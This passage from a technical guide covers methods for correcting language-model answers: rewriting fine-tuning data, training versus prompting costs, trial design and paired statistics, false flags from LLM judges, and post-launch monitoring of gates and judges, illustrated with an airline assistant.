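A deployer can lower α to reduce these drawbacks, or use α as a gate by raising it only when a monitor flags a conversation. The airline would still have to test tool use carefully, since its assistant needs tools to look up bookings. The other three models in the study had at most 8 billion weights and showed smaller, less consistent effects, so it isn't clear how adapters would work on a large commercial model.

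### Rewriting the training data

Training a model to correct one kind of failure can make it worse at other tasks. The risk is greater when the example answers are very different from what the model would write, because learning them requires larger changes to the model. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this difference by rewriting the example answers before training.

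A simple version gives the model a question and an expert's answer and asks it to reword the answer. The result is likely text for a model that has just seen the expert's answer and an instruction to reword it. During fine-tuning, though, the model sees only the question, and the reworded answer may still be unlikely. Wang and colleagues therefore train a rewriter with reinforcement learning:

1. The rewriter produces ten versions of each expert answer.
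2. A program checks the final answer, and a language model checks the reasoning. Versions that fail either check earn nothing.
3. Versions that pass earn more if the original model would be likely to write them given only the question, and if they differ in meaning from the other versions.
4. The finished rewriter produces one version of each training answer. If it fails the checks, the team keeps the expert's answer.

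They fine-tuned three models on mathematics and measured how much general ability each one lost. These are average scores over several benchmarks:

| Model | Measure | Before | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 12.4 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General | 27.3 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 18.9 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | General | 45.2 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
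| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 10.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 40.5 | 32.8 | 37.6 |

Rewriting kept most of the gain in mathematics and prevented more than half of the loss in general performance. When the team stopped rewarding likely wording, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4, which supports their explanation. A rewriter trained on mathematics worked nearly as well on medical questions as one trained on medicine. But all the models are small, and nobody has compared the automatic check of the reasoning with human judgments.

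For the airline, this would mean having the model reword the staff's best replies before training on them, and leaving the passengers' messages unchanged. Correcting the spelling in those messages would remove the unfamiliar inputs that the training is supposed to cover.

### What training costs compared with prompting

Training uses a lot of GPU time once, while prompting adds a little to every request. If training takes T seconds of GPU time and saves s seconds per request, the savings equal the training time after T/s requests. For the 3-billion-weight Llama, Wang and colleagues report 38.2 GPU-hours to train the rewriter, 1.5 to rewrite the data and 5.8 for the fine-tuning, or 45.5 in all. If training replaced a review loop that used two extra seconds of GPU time per request, it would save as much time as it took after about 82,000 requests. A busy airline might handle that many in a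 few days, though the estimate leaves out collecting the data, testing the result, and repeating the work for the next model.

Some trained models don't save anything per request. SCoRe still writes two answers. Reflect-Reasoning needs no extra prompts, but it writes a great deal:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Relative cost if output costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in system prompt | 724 | 238 | 1,914 |
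| Prompted Reflect | 2,682 | 805 | 6,707 |
| Reflect-Reasoning | 724 | 1,424 | 7,844 |

Bell and colleagues point out that their method uses only about 60% as many tokens in total as prompted Reflect. But output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and if they cost more than about 3.2 times as much, the trained model is more expensive to run. In that case, the reason to train is to get better answers.

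Training is also a bigger commitment than prompting, because a bad fine-tune may have damaged abilities that nobody thought to test, while a deployer can replace a bad review prompt in minutes. Reflect-Reasoning avoids part of this problem because its principles stay in the prompt, where the deployer can edit them at any time. Adapters also help because they are easy to switch off. A company that rents a model without access to its weights may have none of these options, in which case its practical choices are better prompts, outside checks or a different model.

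## Testing whether a correction method helps

A correction method is worth deploying if it fixes more answers than it breaks on the inputs a system receives, and no change that needs fewer resources does as well. A trial can check both by running the method and its alternatives on the same inputs. The design below works for prompt rewriting, self-correction, and critique and revision.

### Setting up the trial

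The airline from the earlier examples would take two random samples of real conversations, one of inputs that differ from its model's training data (such as misspelt French messages) and one of ordinary inputs. Neither sample should contain messages that the team used to write the review prompt or tune the gate.

A team testing a correction method should report results on shifted and ordinary inputs separately. Suppose a method raises accuracy by 5 points on shifted inputs and lowers it by 1 point on ordinary ones. Pooling equally sized samples of each would show a gain of 2 points. But if shifted inputs make up only 10% of real traffic, the method lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points.

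Before generating any answers, the team fixes the scoring rule: what counts as acceptable, how software extracts the answer, how blank outputs are handled, and which judge and version to use. These details can change the result. In one of Zhang's checks, Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% on arithmetic after revision when the software applied the model's KEEP or CHANGE decision, but 0% when the software counted only the answers it could extract from the second pass. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which arm of the trial produced them.

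| Arm | What the software does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Sends the first draft | The starting point |
| Better first prompt | Puts the correcting instruction in the original prompt | Whether clearer instructions are enough |
| Resampling | Spends the same compute on independent answers and picks the most common | Whether extra compute is enough |
| Correction always | Corrects every case | The method itself |
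| Gated correction | Corrects only the cases that the gate flags | Whether choosing cases adds anything |

Huang and colleagues used a better first prompt and a vote over resampled answers as controls. A gate that decides when to correct needs to be compared with both never correcting and always correcting. Zhang points out that comparing it only with the first drafts would credit the gate with gains that came from revision.

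For self-correction, both correction arms should start from the same saved drafts, so that any change in an answer comes from the correction. The gated arm can then reuse the revisions already generated. In the other arms, answers are generated from scratch, and some will differ by chance. Running the uncorrected arm twice shows how often that happens.

### Matching the cost of resampling

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared each of seven methods with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, counting every token the method generated, including critiques and discarded drafts. To get votes of different sizes without generating new answers for each size, Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question and repeatedly drew random subsets of them.

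The trial used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and two sets of 150 mathematics problems. Of the 36 comparisons with the vote, none reliably favoured a correction method and ten reliably favoured the vote. On the largest model, Self-Refine and an always-retry version of Reflexion (which has a model reflect on a failed attempt and retry) trailed the vote by 3.6 to 10.1 points. The trial covered only small models and one kind of task, so it doesn't settle what a large model would do, but it shows why a trial of a correction method should include a resampling arm.

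Counting only generated tokens leaves out the cost of reading. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), which argues for refinement, estimates the compute for a model with P weights as

2P × (input tokens + output tokens),

summed over all calls, plus the cost of any separate verifier. This raises the measured cost of a review loop, because each call sends the conversation and the draft back to the model.

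Voting doesn't work for open-ended replies, but a separate model can pick one of several drafts, as long as the trial doesn't also use that model to score the result.

### Counting fixes and breaks

McNemar's test, introduced earlier for comparing English and French requests, also works for two arms of a trial, which give a pair of results for each input. It uses only the number of fixes, F, and the number of breaks, B, which would be about equal if correction made no difference. The test statistic is

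(F − B)²/(F + B).

With 30 fixes and 12 breaks, the test statistic is (30 − 12)²/(30 + 12), or about 7.7. The probability of a split at least this uneven occurring by chance is about 0.006. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 6.9 and a probability of 0.009. When there are few changes, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does when there are fewer than 25.

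A confidence interval shows how large the benefit might be, which the test doesn't measure. If those 42 changes came from 500 inputs, accuracy rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 6.1. Pairing makes this interval much narrower. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains, pairing controls for differences in how hard the inputs are. Two separate samples of 500, with accuracies of 80% and 83.6%, would give an interval from −1.2 to 8.4 points, which includes zero.

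Comparing four arms with the uncorrected one makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance than a single comparison would. Holm's method, which Mirzaei used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-value of 0.006 above would still be significant, since it is below 0.05/4.

Messages from the same passenger also tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a statistical model that handles several systems and clusters of related questions at once. A simpler precaution is to include only one message per passenger.

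### A gate in deployment

In an illustrative example, an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong. Its correction method fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones. A gate flags 60% of the wrong answers (240) and 5% of the right ones (480).

| Policy | Answers revised | Fixed | Broken | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Correct everything | 10,000 | 160 | 192 | 432 |
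| Correct what the gate flags | 720 | 96 | about 10 | about 314 |

Correcting every output makes the assistant slightly worse, as the gain condition for self-correction predicts. Applying the same method only to the outputs the gate selects makes the assistant clearly better, even though the gate misses 40% of the errors.

The calculation assumes that the 40% fix rate and the 2% break rate also hold among flagged answers. They may not, because a gate tends to flag right answers that look doubtful, and a reviewer may be more likely to spoil those. In the worst case consistent with the overall rates, all 192 breakable answers are among the 480 right answers flagged, and all 160 fixable errors are among the 160 wrong answers the gate missed. The reviewer would then fix nothing and break 192 answers. If the reviewer does fix 96 errors, the gate helps only if the reviewer breaks fewer than 96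 of the 480 flagged right answers, or 20%. The team therefore needs to measure both rates on flagged answers.

Even 10,000 answers wouldn't firmly establish that correcting everything does harm. With 160 fixes and 192 breaks, the test statistic is 2.9 and the p-value is about 0.09. The gate's result is far clearer, with a test statistic of about 70.

A break may also do more harm than a fix does good. Zhang proposes scoring a policy by its fixes minus λ times its breaks, minus a penalty for compute, where λ is the harm of a break relative to the benefit of a fix. Without the compute penalty, this gate is worthwhile if λ is below 10. The airline might choose a high λ if passengers act on its answers immediately.

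### When failures are rare, most flags can be false

Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers contain a serious failure, and a judge catches 90% of these failures but wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable answers. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable answers, so only 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31%, are correct. Counting every flag as a failure gives a failure rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate.

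The same errors make a correction method look less effective than it is. If a method halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls by only 15%, to 2.44%.

The judge's errors also create fixes and breaks that never happened. Suppose revision rewords all 9,900 good answers without changing their quality. If the judge's errors on each draft and its revision are independent, it will report about 194 fixes and 194 breaks among these answers. A judge often makes the same mistake on both versions, which reduces these counts. If revision leaves an answer unchanged, the team should score it once and use that score for both arms.

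False alarms are a common problem in real use. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models as citation checkers, estimates that if 2% of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report on the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI products for schools. A second judge re-examined 140,000 failures those judges had flagged and couldn't confirm 94% of them.

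The MagicSchool team then rewrote its scoring instructions so that judges would fail only clear cases, and chose a judge model for each kind of failure. It ran many of the judges several times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it. On a synthetic benchmark, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set. But the team had made those failures unmistakable, so the result doesn't show how many subtle failures the stricter rule misses.

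### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label a sample of the same answers, the team can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the measured rate. Let p be the share of answers that the judge flags, s the share of bad answers it flags, and v the share of good answers it flags. The corrected failure rate is

(p − v)/(s − v).

In the example, (2.88% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) recovers the true rate of 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an equivalent formula, with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in both the test results and the human labels. The formula remains valid when failures become more or less common, as long as s and v stay the same.

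When failures are rare, v, the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags, matters most and takes many labels to estimate. If the judge wrongly flags 4 of 200 good answers, v is probably somewhere between 0.8% and 5%. The corrected failure rate would be 2.3% if v were 0.8%, and negative if v were above 2.88%. Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide the labelling between good and bad answers. In this example, their rule gives about 15 good answers for every bad one.

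It may be better to have people check all 288 flags and a random sample of the answers the judge passed. Checking the flags finds the 90 failures the judge caught, and checking the sample gives an estimate of how many it missed. Lee and colleagues also found that, on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, using the labels directly would give a more precise estimate than using them to correct any of the seven judges tested. The correction could be more precise on an easier benchmark.

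A bigger danger is that the judge's error rates may differ between arms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from one judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimated error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

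Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that uses separate human labels for each model. For each one, it calculates

share right in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all test answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample),

where λ here is a weight that is small when the judge is unreliable. This put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, which is too much. No correction fully rescued a judge this poor.

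In a trial of a correction method, the judge's error rate could also differ between drafts and revisions, because revisions may be longer or use the words of a principle that the judge is checking. People should therefore label answers from every arm. If the error rates clearly differ, people need to confirm the judge's verdict on which answers are better.

### Delay and token cost

The gate in the illustrative example revises 720 answers to remove about 86 errors, roughly eight revisions per error. It also has to examine all 10,000 drafts, which can use more tokens than the revisions if the gate is itself a model call. Gating can still save tokens overall, as it did for Reflect.

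The saving depends heavily on the task. Zhang estimates that gating saved a median of 56.5% of the revision tokens on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and 2% on Corr2Cause. These figures exclude the compute needed to run the gate and reprocess the prompts.

Average delay can be misleading. Suppose a draft takes 2 seconds, the gate half a second, and a revision 4 seconds. The average wait is 2.8 seconds, but the 7.2% of passengers whose answers the gate flags wait 6.5 seconds. The software also can't show the draft as the model writes it, because the gate may reject it. Resampling can use as many tokens with less delay, since the model can write several answers at once.

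### Monitoring after launch

The fix and break rates measured in a trial can change after release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible sources of change, including users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, and the refusal policy.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction loop at Netflix. A model writes a short explanation of why Netflix recommends a title, and judges check it. If the explanation fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the software drops the explanation.

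Each week, people label about 300 explanations, drawn in fixed proportions from those that Netflix served unrevised, served after revision, and dropped. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority rating becomes its label. The team gets an alert if a judge's rate of agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average, so the threshold is lower in weeks when people also find the cases hard. No alert occurred during a five-week test, so the plan for re-tuning the judges has not yet been used in practice.

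The airline could likewise sample flagged and unflagged answers each week. It should save every draft with its revision, so that people can grade both without knowing which is which and keep counting how many answers the revision fixes and how many it breaks. Errors among the unflagged answers are ones the gate missed. If the airline samples flagged answers more heavily, it has to correct for that when estimating the overall error rate.

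The judge can also change. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't become less accurate. To detect such changes, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors. Neither the answers nor the labels change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge.

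Repeated checking needs a test designed for it. When Li ran a standard 5% test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets, with a stake that starts at 1 and grows when the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels departs from its original average. If nothing has changed, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. Watching several criteria requires a limit higher than 20. The method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs.

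A judge can become less accurate without changing, because new kinds of input can expose mistakes that the old ones didn't. *PromptOps* (2026) counts this as judge drift too. Fixed anchors can't detect it, so the airline needs fresh human labels as well as the anchors.

### Signs that the gate or rewriter has drifted

| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The judge's scores on the anchors | The judge has changed |
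| More first drafts fail, and people agree that they are bad | The main model or the inputs have changed |
| The gate flags fewer answers, and people find more errors among the rest | The gate is missing errors |
| The gate flags more answers, and more of them are right | The gate is raising more false alarms |
| The rewriter drops more names, dates or amounts | The rewriter or the messages have changed |

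If the gate that decides when to correct an answer stops triggering corrections, the method can appear to have improved, because compute use falls and correct answers are no longer changed to wrong ones. In Mirzaei's trial, the original version of Reflexion retried only when the model labelled its own answer wrong. The smallest model labelled all its answers correct, so it never retried. Adding a few known bad drafts to the gate's input each week would quickly expose this failure.

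The airline can test the rewriter by running the same saved messages through it each week. If the rewrites change in meaning, the rewriter or its instructions have changed. If they stay the same while people find more errors in live rewrites, passengers are probably sending messages that the rewriter can't handle. The airline can then pass the original messages straight to the main model until it fixes the rewriter.
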